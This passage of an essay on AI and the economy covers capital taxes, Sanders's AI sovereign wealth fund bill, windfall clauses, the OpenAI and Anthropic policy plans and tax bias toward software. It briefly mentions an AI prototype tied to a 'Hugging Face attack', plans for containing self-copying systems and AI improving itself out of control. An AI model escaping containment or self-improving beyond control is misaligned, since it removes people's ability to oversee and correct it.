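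Trammell and Patel conclude from this that a steeply progressive tax on capital, or on income from it, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. They especially favor taxing large inheritances, because people care less about what they leave to heirs than about what they can spend, so an inheritance tax would reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital. They accept that taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today. Taxing land and minerals would avoid this, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income.

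The tax would have to be global, and they doubt that governments could keep it global. Today large countries can easily punish tax havens. In 2010, for example, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. In an automated economy, a haven might attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. The minimum tax's history supports their pessimism, since one large country won an exception to a much milder tax within two years of its start.

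### Three replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share will fall to zero. He points out that capital can grow without limit only if its return always covers what savers demand plus what they lose as machines become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, new machines must earn 33 percent a year forever, however many already exist. He thinks the capital share might instead settle at 70 or 80 percent. This is a good objection to the most extreme forecast, but if people own capital as unequally as they do now, a capital share of 80 percent would still be enough to cause the problem.

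Albrecht also argues that the tax would lower workers' wages. If savers require a 5 percent return after tax and the government takes half of the return, they will finance only machines that earn at least 10 percent. Nobody builds the machines that would have earned 7 percent, so output falls, and wages fall with it. A global tax stops capital from moving abroad but cannot make people save. This effect matters as long as most people live on wages, and it is why Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption first. It matters less if the government pays workers more than they lose in wages, and hardly at all once wages are close to zero.

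Trammell and Patel have since accepted that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally, would be more efficient in a simple automated economy, but they still object that it would leave a few people owning nearly everything. Someone who cares only about living standards could accept that outcome if the payments continued, but not someone who worries about who controls the government, because the recipients would depend on the owners' consent.

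A reader who worked on the theory of gradual disempowerment gave a more radical reply, that AI systems will probably end up owning the capital. Trammell and Patel assume that human owners and their heirs will keep the capital and that courts will protect their property indefinitely. If they are wrong, a tax on rich people would come too late or fall on the wrong owners.

### What reaches countries without AI companies

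Like Boix, Trammell expects poor countries to lose the advantage of cheap labour once machines no longer need workers. He argues in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* that these countries could then stop catching up with rich ones. A country's income would depend mostly on how much capital it started with. Minerals would help some countries, though foreigners often own them, as they do about half of South Africa's.

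The global minimum tax does little for countries where AI companies have customers but book no profit. The country where a company books its profit has the first right to collect the top-up tax. If it doesn't, the company's home country can. If people in Kenya pay for an American chatbot and the profit appears in Ireland, Ireland can tax that profit but Kenya cannot. Kenya can charge VAT on the subscriptions, but its own residents then pay the tax.

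Developing countries have therefore pushed for a tax convention at the United Nations, where they have a majority. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved the terms for negotiating one, with the United States, Britain, Japan and six others voting against. The American delegation walked out of the talks in February 2025. The remaining countries are negotiating a framework convention and two protocols, one of them on income from cross-border services, and are due to submit the texts in late 2027.

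That protocol could matter for AI. If a Kenyan bank pays a foreign developer $1 million for AI services, Kenya usually cannot tax the developer's profit unless the developer has an office there. A 10 percent tax on the payment itself would bring in $100,000, though the developer might raise its price to compensate. The convention would not bind the United States if it stayed out, and Washington has threatened tariffs over similar taxes. Campaigners still prefer the UN to the OECD. Tax Justice Network's *EU losing 5 times Greenland's GDP to Trump's tax conquest, experts warn* criticizes EU governments for accepting the American exception without public debate, even though, by its estimate, they lose €14 billion a year to tax avoidance by American companies.

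### The windfall clause

Companies could also promise to share their profits without waiting for governments. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a binding contract in which an AI company agrees to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. For example, a company might owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent on anything higher. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $150 billion would give $300 million. One that earned $2.4 trillion would give about $251 billion, more than the minimum tax is likely to raise from all companies together.

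The clause's main advantage over a national tax is that the money could go to people in any country. A company also gives up little by signing early, when such profits seem unlikely, and it may win goodwill. Korinek and Lockwood list the clause among the measures to take before AI displaces much labour. But with trillions at stake, the company's directors would have a strong incentive to avoid paying, for example by earning the profits in an affiliate that never signed. The recipients would also have no vote on how the company distributed the money.

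No major AI company appears to have adopted such a clause. The nearest equivalent was at OpenAI, which in 2019 capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the non-profit that controlled it. In 2025, when very large profits seemed more plausible, the company replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and the non-profit received about a quarter of them.

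## The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act and public ownership

A company can drop a voluntary promise before it costs the company any money, so some politicians want the public to own part of the AI companies. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who calls himself a democratic socialist, has gone furthest. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would give a public fund half the shares of every large AI company. The fund would share its income with Americans and use its votes to influence what the companies do.

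Sanders argues that AI is a public resource because developers trained it on generations of books, code, art and conversation, mostly without paying for them, and that the public should therefore share in the wealth it creates. His argument seems to support sharing that wealth more widely than he proposes. People all over the world created that material, so a Kenyan novelist has as good a claim as an American one, but the bill provides only for people in the United States.

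### Which companies would have to pay

A company qualifies if it takes in more than $200 million a year from running AI data centres, making the computing equipment for them, making advanced robots, or developing, distributing or selling large models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10^25 calculations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The Treasury would adjust this figure every year.

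These categories cover many companies that don't make chatbots. Nvidia would qualify because of its chips, and a maker of self-driving tractors might qualify as a robotics company. Because the test is based on receipts, not profits, a company losing billions would still owe the tax. The definition also has no nationality requirement, so read literally, it covers Taiwan's TSMC. However, Sanders presents the bill as a tax on American companies, and the US government would struggle to make a Taiwanese company issue shares.

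Many of these companies also have other businesses, which the Federal Trade Commission would make them separate from their AI business within 90 days. The AI company could not own, lend to or share directors with any other kind of business, and no other kind of business could own it. Google would have to split its Gemini models and data centres from its search engine, even though its search pages now include answers from Gemini. Microsoft would have to give up its stake in OpenAI. Ninety days is very short for this. AT&T had almost two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so in 1982.

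### A tax paid in new shares

A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and hand them to the fund. The existing owners would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. If a share was worth $1,000 before, it would be worth about $500 afterwards, even if investors still valued the business the same. The company would have to do this for every class of share. If a founder controls a company through special shares with ten votes each, the fund would hold just as many of those shares as the founder.

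Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the fund has to keep its 50 percent stake, so whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves $45 billion for the earlier private owners, $5 billion less than they had before.

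Frontier AI developers keep raising enormous sums, and the bill would give them a strong reason to borrow the money instead of selling shares. The added debt would make bankruptcy more likely if profits disappointed, and the bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue them.

A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still count as American under the Act if the same shareholders still owned most of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it did significant business there. These rules would not stop an engineer from founding a new company in Canada, and critics quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to go abroad.

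### Seven commissioners and half the votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would choose four of its seven members from names supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from names supplied by the speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve for five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in an AI company or have worked for one in the previous two years.

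The fund's half of the shares would be just short of a majority, but some shareholders never vote. If the owners of 80 percent of the private shares voted, the fund would cast 56 percent of all votes, usually enough to choose the board. The commission and the directors it chose would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, a list that does not include high profits. Directors could put these goals ahead of the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

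Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Sanders as wanting the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Directors would have one advantage over most regulators because they can ask about a system long before its release. A director at OpenAI, for example, could have asked how the company was containing the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

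### What $7 trillion would pay

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's size from share values in June 2026. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. Divided among about 340 million people, that is roughly $1,030 each per year, or $86 a month. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) is wrong about the period.)

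| | Value of the fund | Paid out each year | Per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 values | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| Share values halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| Share values rise fivefold | $35 trillion | $1,750 billion | $5,147 |
| June values, but companies pay dividends of only 0.5% | $7 trillion | $35 billion | $103 |

Even with the fivefold rise, the payment would be only about a third of the official poverty line for a person living alone, which is around $16,000. To pay everyone that much, the fund would have to grow about sixteenfold, to $109 trillion, which is close to the world's current annual output. That might happen if AI made the economy many times larger, but until then the payment would supplement wages rather than replace them.

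The money is also not guaranteed, although the office promised in its press release that it would be. The bill only authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, less running costs. Congress would have to vote for the money every time, and could spend it on health care or housing instead of cheques.

The last row of the table shows the more basic problem. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, points out that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their earnings, and that a 5 percent dividend is about ten times the usual rate. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to get $350 billion. S&P 500 companies together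 paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

The bill does not require the fund to sell shares. It could sell them to raise cash, but it would lose votes as it did. Cameron concludes that the government cannot sustainably have both the money and the control. This is too strong as a general rule, because the Norwegian state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, votes its shares and collects large dividends. But Equinor is a mature company with steady profits, and Cameron is probably right about companies that still spend everything they can raise.

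### How Alaska and Norway built their funds

Sanders cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. Both have large public funds, but they built them quite differently.

| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Sanders's fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil | The state's oil and gas revenue | New shares in AI companies |
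| Size | Over $89 billion | Over $2 trillion | $7 trillion (estimate) |
| Holdings | Shares, bonds and property around the world | Small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, plus bonds and property | Half of each large AI company |
| Yearly spending | 5% of a five-year average value | About 3%, the expected return after inflation | 5% of the average value in that year |
| Use | State budget and cash dividends | Public services | Cash or services, as Congress decides |

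Alaska's total comes from the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, and Norway's from Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that both governments started with cash from a resource they already owned or controlled. They used the cash to buy assets that had little to do with oil. If the oil price collapses, Norway's government loses revenue but still owns part of thousands of other businesses. If Norway had followed Sanders's plan, it would own half of each oil company and nothing else.

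Oil is also easier to turn into income than shares in a young company. A government can sell a barrel today at a known price, and the oil field cannot move to another country. The shares are a claim on profits the company may never make, and their value depends on engineers who can resign and investors who can put their money elsewhere.

Sanders's formula would also make payments less steady. If AI shares halved after five stable years, the payment would fall from $1,029 to $515 within about a year. With Alaska's five-year average, it would fall only to $926 in the first year.

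Alaska's dividend has varied widely, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, mainly because legislators now set the amount each year and weigh it against schools and other spending. Sanders's bill would leave Congress with the same choice.

### From philanthropy to kill switches

A wealth fund is one of several ways to share the income from capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks these schemes by how much control citizens would get over the capital itself.

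Philanthropy gives citizens no power over the owners. It could last in principle if rich owners needed each other's cooperation and cooperated only with those who gave, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that. Under a universal basic income, citizens receive cash and influence the owners only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state a shareholder's powers, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, even though the government might lose tax revenue. Universal basic capital gives the shares to citizens, who collect the dividends and cast the shareholder votes directly.

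In the most extreme version, each citizen would own specific machinery and have a device to redirect, shut down or even destroy it. Trammell and Ho compare this power to the threat of a strike, which no longer works once robots do the work. Citizens with kill switches would resemble the well-organised poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, who got money even without the vote. But the switches would also let an extortionist or a hacker turn off a hospital's power supply, and owners would have strong reason to build spare machines without them. Trammell and Ho acknowledge immense risks and use the idea mainly to show how far the principle goes.

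The order is not strict, because a fund with half the votes could steer a company far more effectively than 340 million small shareholders who ignore their ballots. But each person's influence over Sanders's fund would be remote, since citizens elect the president and Congress, who would choose the commissioners, who would choose the directors.

Trammell and Ho also ask why the state should provide capital when it could pay cash and let people buy shares if they wanted them. They give three possible reasons. First, people may save too little or invest badly. Second, a large fund can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors, and can coordinate its votes. Third, ownership affects other people. In a world of self-replicating drones, a few very rich owners could turn their wealth into force, so each person who holds some capital also protects others. The third reason seems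 the strongest. Someone who spends her whole basic income on rent has made a sensible choice for herself, but if everyone does the same, a few owners end up with all the capital.

They think control may not be necessary. Rich people already pay taxes that support others, partly because everyone else's taxes pay for the courts that punish cheats. This arrangement could continue after wages disappear, but it could also break down if the wealthy renegotiated it among themselves, leaving people without capital little say in the new terms.

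### Objections about law and money

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. It also requires any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, to be divided among the states by population, which is hardly possible for a tax on AI companies. Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise on AI activity, which avoids both rules if judges accept the label. They might reject it because a tax of half the company, regardless of its earnings that year, closely resembles a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on American shareholders in foreign companies but declined to decide whether Congress may tax wealth.

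Fortune (2026) cites the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company created in the 1930s. Private power companies called it unconstitutional but lost in court. But the Authority built its own dams and paid the private companies whose networks it took over. Buying the AI shares would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year.

The $7 trillion figure is doubtful. Many AI companies are not publicly traded, so the Treasury would have to estimate their value from recent share sales or appraisals. The figure also assumes that the law would not change what investors would pay for shares. Cameron objects that the fund cannot be worth $7 trillion if the government takes half of each company with the stated aim of slowing it down. If investors expected the commission to reduce future profits by 30 percent, the yearly payment would start at about $720.

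The American Action Forum, a conservative research group, expects the bill to slow innovation. The tax would apply to every new company that reached $200 million in receipts, and investors would anticipate it. Someone who put $100 million into a start-up hoping for $1 billion would have to settle for $500 million. The fund would take half the gains from successful companies without covering any of the losses from failed ones. The best reply is that a tax on existing wealth cannot discourage the work that created it, but this bill would also tax wealth created later.

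Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent, and companies still drill there because the state also bears about the same share of their costs through deductions and refunds. Congress could copy this by making the fund buy half of each new share issue. In the earlier example, the fund would pay $5 billion of the $10 billion and the old owners would lose nothing, but the public would be risking its own money.

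That risk would be concentrated in one industry. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, and a similar fall would reduce the payment to about $226. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses, since the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The Treasury would lose no invested money, but families that had come to rely on the payments would lose income. A crash would also reduce tax revenue just when Congress had to decide whether to replace the lost payments.

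### An owner that also regulates

DeHaven also objects that a government cannot be neutral towards companies it partly owns while it also buys from, taxes, investigates and can prosecute them. The Federal Trade Commission, which has already sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, would be investigating companies half owned by the same government. If a new safety rule lowered AI share values by 10 percent, it would cost each American about $103 a year. That loss would give voters a new reason to oppose the rule, though they might still want it.

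One answer, suggested in an essay in Tech Policy Press, is for the government to give up control and take only small non-voting stakes, or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The government could not run the companies but would still gain from their profits. It would also lose the power to block company decisions, which Sanders cares about most.

Capture by a president is the more serious danger. If one party held the White House and both chambers of Congress, its leaders would draw up every list of candidates. They could fill four of the seven seats with loyal party members and the rest with agreeable people from outside the party. The commissioners' protection against dismissal might not hold in court. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Donald Trump remove members of two other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued. A president who controlled the commission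 could influence the boards of nearly all the country's large AI developers, chip designers and robot makers. To limit this, the bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter and forbid it to coordinate competing companies, but a president could still pressure directors privately.

The bill would therefore bring the United States closer to the case in which the government owns the dominant AI systems and only elections restrain it. Leaving ownership with a few founders is also dangerous because, as Sanders rightly says, voters cannot remove them. A fund with 10 or 20 percent of the votes and several independent managers might avoid both extremes, though it would pay less.

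### Gifts, small stakes and grid connections

Brad Gerstner, who invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, wants founders and companies to donate shares for the benefit of all citizens. He is also the leading advocate of Trump Accounts, new investment accounts for most American children. Roll (2026) describes the alarm when the press reported that officials might let billionaires donate shares directly to these accounts, because one child could receive shares in the next Nvidia and another shares in the next Enron. Gerstner called the report misleading.

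Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*, reports that Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, soon afterwards promised one SpaceX share, then worth $165, to each of more than 2 million children, with a focus on poorer families in Texas. The children would own the shares themselves, which partly answers Stanford's complaint, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, that public ownership plans leave the shares with the government. But the gift was voluntary, and Shotwell chose who would benefit.

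The Trump administration has discussed something between a gift and a public fund. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that a stake in AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). OpenAI, which had already proposed a public wealth fund, was keen. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to meet Sanders and told him that he liked the general idea but could not support a 50 percent stake, according to Cappelletti and Kim's *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* (2026). A month later Altman was floating a 5 percent stake in each leading company, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026).

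At the $850 billion valuation in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth about $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American. A fund that paid out 5 percent a year would give each person about $6 annually. The administration would probably also need Congress's permission to hold the shares, according to Fortune (2026). Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. The government has nevertheless acquired stakes in as many as 30 companies, including 10 percent of Intel, and when Trump was asked about an AI stake in October, he said "I might." David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called government equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax", according to Nusca (2026).

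A small gift could give the companies more influence than a large tax would. Morin (2026) argues in *Issue #23* that a company owes nothing more after paying a tax, while a gift creates a relationship between the giver and the government that regulates it. Zuckerman similarly suspects that AI companies want a fund partly as protection against regulation and Chinese competition. Giving companies that influence or protection in return for about $6 a year per citizen would be a bad bargain for the public.

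In *A Piece of the Machine*, Liam Byrne (2026), a Labour member of the British Parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of a company's gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help produce them. Access to the electricity grid is one example. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied to join the British grid, and Microsoft has received connection dates as late as 2033, so a company might well give up some shares to connect years earlier.

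Byrne's plan is closer to the Norwegian model than Sanders's is, because the public would be selling access to something it controls. It also avoids most of the argument about confiscation, since companies could refuse the deal. But Britain would mostly gain stakes in domestic projects, while much of the profit from AI would still go to American developers. The government would also have to decide whether to connect a paying data centre to the grid before a housing estate or a hospital.

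### Polls and prospects

The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about Sanders's idea on 18 and 19 June 2026. According to its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), half read that Sanders had proposed a law to "require artificial intelligence companies to transfer 50% of their stock", with the shares going to "a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same question with "a Senator" in place of his name.

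| | Support | Oppose | Support among Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "a Senator" | 69% | 32% | 59% |
| "Senator Bernie Sanders" | 64% | 36% | 48% |

The figures for Republicans are from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Each half of the sample has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the overall 5-point difference could be due to chance.

The wording probably increased support for the proposal. Respondents could not answer "don't know", and most supporters chose "somewhat support". The question did not mention that the government would vote the shares, or that existing shares, including those in pension funds, would lose about half their value. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports an earlier poll that month in which people could choose any number of seven AI policies. A tax on AI companies to pay for a dividend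 was the most popular, but only 39.9 percent chose it. The idea is popular, but support is probably lower than the seven in ten that the first poll suggests.

Sanders's bill has passed neither chamber. Roll Call wrote in June that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

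## Competing plans for a new social contract

A social contract here means what citizens owe their society and what it owes them. Most rich countries expect healthy adults to work and pay taxes. In return, people get wages, a pension, help when they lose a job, and some standing among those who know them. If AI did most of the work, many people could not meet these expectations, and society would have to decide what it still owed them and why. Sanders would give them half of every large AI company. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published its own plan, and the economist Daron Acemoglu argued for steering the technology so that people keep good jobs.

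### OpenAI's list of ideas

OpenAI published its 13-page plan in April, ten weeks before Sanders introduced his bill. The plan compares the arrival of superintelligence to industrialisation and calls for reforms on the scale of the New Deal, the American labour and welfare laws of the 1930s. The accompanying web page, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

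The largest proposal in OpenAI's plan is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. It would invest in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, so a crash in AI shares would hurt it less than Sanders's fund. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* points out that OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. In 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that companies above a certain value hand over 2.5 percent of that value every year in new shares. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* notes that this idea is missing from the new plan. Under Altman's 2021 proposal, a fund that kept all its shares would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and, after 28, would reach the 50 percent stake that he told Sanders he could not support.

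OpenAI also wants to shift taxes from wages to capital, because it expects automation to erode the payroll taxes that fund pensions and health care. It suggests higher taxes on large capital gains, company profits and lasting returns from AI, and perhaps on automated labour. According to CFO Dive, OpenAI would pair these taxes with incentives for firms to keep and retrain their workers.

One plan would automatically expand unemployment benefits, pay emergency cash and hand out training vouchers if measures of job loss passed a set threshold. Help would arrive faster because Congress would not have to pass a new law in every crisis, and the extra support would end as conditions improved. Crews (2026), in *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, doubts that social programmes often end in practice. Some do, such as the weekly $300 that Congress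 added to unemployment benefits during the pandemic, which stopped in September 2021 as the law required.

OpenAI wants employers and unions to test a 32-hour week with no loss of pay or output, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Workers would have to be 25 percent more productive per hour to do 40 hours of work in 32. An employer could instead use that gain to dismiss a fifth of its staff, and OpenAI proposes incentives for the shorter week rather than a rule requiring it.

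OpenAI's "Right to AI" would give everyone free or cheap access to a basic level of the technology, an effort the company compares to literacy campaigns and rural electrification. A right normally lets a person demand something from somebody, but OpenAI does not say who would have to provide this access. Another proposal would attach health insurance and pensions to the person instead of the job. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) likes this idea because workers could change jobs more easily. In many rich countries outside the United States, people already keep their health cover when they leave an employer.

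The second half of the plan is about safety. OpenAI proposes "model-containment playbooks" for dangerous systems that copy themselves or that anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a system, so companies and governments would agree in advance how to limit the damage, much as health authorities plan for an epidemic. Companies would also report near misses, such as unexpected abilities or worrying reasoning, to a designated authority. The need for this became clear in July, because nobody outside OpenAI had heard of the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

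| Proposal | What OpenAI specifies | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public wealth fund | A wide spread of investments, with returns that could go to every citizen | Size, source of money, who would vote the shares |
| Taxes on capital | Which kinds of income to tax | All the rates |
| Automatic safety net | A list of benefits that start and stop at a threshold | The threshold and the amounts |
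| Shorter week | 32 hours, same pay, same output | How long the trials last, what employers receive |
| Right to AI | Free or low-cost basic access | Who pays, and whether anyone could enforce it |
| Containment playbooks | Coordinated steps, agreed in advance | Who would be in command |

OpenAI's plan does call for frontier developers to adopt structures such as the public benefit corporation, an existing legal form that requires directors to consider the public as well as shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic already have this form, so the proposal would not require either company to restructure.

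In August OpenAI paid other organisations to work on some of the gaps. More than 400 people and groups had responded to its call, and *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the 14 projects OpenAI chose. They share $1 million in cash, about $71,000 each on average, and up to $1 million in credit for using OpenAI's models. The American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will link signs of disruption to particular policies, which might produce the missing thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control and specify when companies should alert the government.

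The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance", which pays out when a whole occupation changes. This could work better than insurance against losing a job to AI, because it is much easier to measure a fall in demand for translators than to prove why one translator was dismissed. The projects last six months, and their results are due in 2027.

### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

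In June, Anthropic (2026) published its plan for jobs together with Amodei's proposal to license models. The plan sorts its measures by how bad unemployment becomes.

At about 5 percent, governments would mainly prepare. They would collect better data, partly by making AI companies report how customers use their systems, and set up a small unit to watch for trouble. They would also modernise unemployment offices, some of which took months to pay emergency benefits during the pandemic.

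At this stage, Anthropic would add wage insurance, which tops up the income of people who have to take a worse-paid job. An older American scheme paid workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and, because of the cap, $4,000 in the second. Anthropic cites American research in which wage insurance got enough people back to work to pay for itself, though studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

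Companies that moved workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them would get tax credits for several years. Such credits can be wasteful. If a firm would have kept 90 of 100 workers whose jobs AI affects, and a credit of $5,000 per worker persuades it to keep all 100, the government spends $500,000 to save ten jobs. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of fraud and of propping up unproductive firms. Amodei thinks governments should readily accept such costs because he expects AI's productivity gains to outweigh them.

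Anthropic also wants to extend the new Trump Accounts from children to young adults, then to workers in exposed occupations and eventually to everyone of working age. At a 5 percent return, $1,000 deposited for a newborn grows to about $2,400 after 18 years, which is a modest help. A bookkeeper who loses her job three years after opening an account with the same amount would have $1,158. Anthropic admits that the accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses in the near future.

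At 10 percent unemployment, benefits would automatically last longer, and people who had used them up would receive monthly payments. Anthropic would also support rules on how quickly firms may displace workers, as long as the rules applied to every firm. This is a real concession from a company that sells AI software, but such rules would slow customers' use of AI and not necessarily the development of new models.

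If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, the government would have to support a large part of the workforce for years. Anthropic's plan is most detailed for the mildest case. For this one, Anthropic mentions a universal basic income, public funds and taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use, but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". It also warns that some of its early measures could do harm if this happened. Wage insurance and retention credits tie income more closely to having a job, which doesn't help if most people can no longer get one.

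The main trigger in Anthropic's plan is the unemployment rate, which is a flawed measure because it can fall when people leave the labour force, as it did in November 2026. Anthropic also wants governments to watch labour force participation and workers' share of income, but the plan sets levels only for unemployment. It also doesn't specify which historical peak in unemployment it means. American unemployment was about 25 percent in 1933 and 14.8 percent in April 2020, a difference equal to about 17 million workers in today's labour force.

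In July Anthropic's economist, Peter McCrory, reported that 18 months of company research had found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Fortune (2026) contrasts this finding with Amodei's warnings. The finding and the warnings are compatible if the plan is a kind of insurance, which is easier to agree on before anyone needs it.

### How liberalism lost working people

Acemoglu's *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, published in August 2026, begins well before AI. In an essay for Prospect, he argues that liberal democracy was popular in the decades after the Second World War because it shared the gains from growth through good jobs and public services. From about 1980, computers, automation and global trade raised graduates' pay, while good jobs for people without degrees disappeared.

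Graduates then gained influence in the centre-left parties that manual workers had once supported. These parties paid less attention to jobs and more to identity, and right-wing parties turned the resulting anger against liberal democracy. IWB Blog's summary of the book repeats Acemoglu's story of a meeting of left-leaning foundations about inequality. The speakers talked about gender, race and sexual minorities, and to his surprise nobody commented on the falling wages of workers without degrees.

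The economic part of this account fits the United States better than some other countries. In Sweden, for example, wage differences remain fairly small, yet a nationalist party won a fifth of the vote in 2022. Acemoglu's cultural explanation has to account for more of the nationalist support in such places. AI may also change who feels abandoned. Young programmers and other office workers seem to be among the first to lose opportunities, while electricians are much less exposed, so the next wave of discontent could come from graduates.

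Acemoglu calls his remedy "working-class liberalism". Its political part would let local communities decide more for themselves, including on religion and public services, so that people with different values could live under the same national government. He would protect individual liberties and everyone's right to leave a community, although leaving is expensive for someone who has to sell a house and find another job.

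The economic part of Acemoglu's plan is to make AI increase what workers can do. An AI system could help an electrician find faults in a complicated grid by comparing sensor readings with past failures. Another could mark quizzes and suggest how a teacher might divide a class into small groups. Acemoglu doesn't oppose automation itself, but he thinks companies automate too much because cutting labour costs brings quick and predictable returns. He thinks developers who aim for AGI make this worse because they are trying to build a replacement for people.

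### A tax code that favours machines

Governments could steer technology by changing what firms pay for workers and machines. Employers now pay tax on wages but not on software that does the same job. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* notes that a $100,000 salary brings in income tax and social security contributions from both employer and employee, while the same value produced by AI brings in only tax on the company's profit, after deductions.

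Suppose an American firm can pay a worker $60,000 a year or rent software that does her job for $62,000. It can deduct either cost from its profits immediately, so the tax on profits does not affect the choice.

| | Worker | Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price before tax | $60,000 | $62,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax (7.65%) | $4,590 | $0 |
| Cost to the firm | $64,590 | $62,000 |

The firm saves $2,590 by choosing the option that costs $2,000 more before tax. The worker loses her job, the government loses about $9,200 in payroll taxes from the firm and the worker, and the economy gains nothing.

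Training can also face a higher tax than machines. In a proposal summarised by Anthropic, Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center objects that American firms can deduct the cost of AI systems immediately, while employees can receive only $5,250 a year in tax-free educational assistance. If a firm pays $15,000 to retrain a bookkeeper as a nurse, the other $9,750 counts as part of her pay. With income tax at 22 percent plus payroll taxes, she and the firm together owe about $3,600 on that amount.

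A government could remove the bias by cutting taxes on wages or by taxing software at the same rate. *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* (Timcke, 2025) proposes taxing spending on hiring and training people at the same marginal rate as spending on equipment and software. In the example, a 7.65 percent tax on the software would raise its price to $66,743, and the worker would keep her job.

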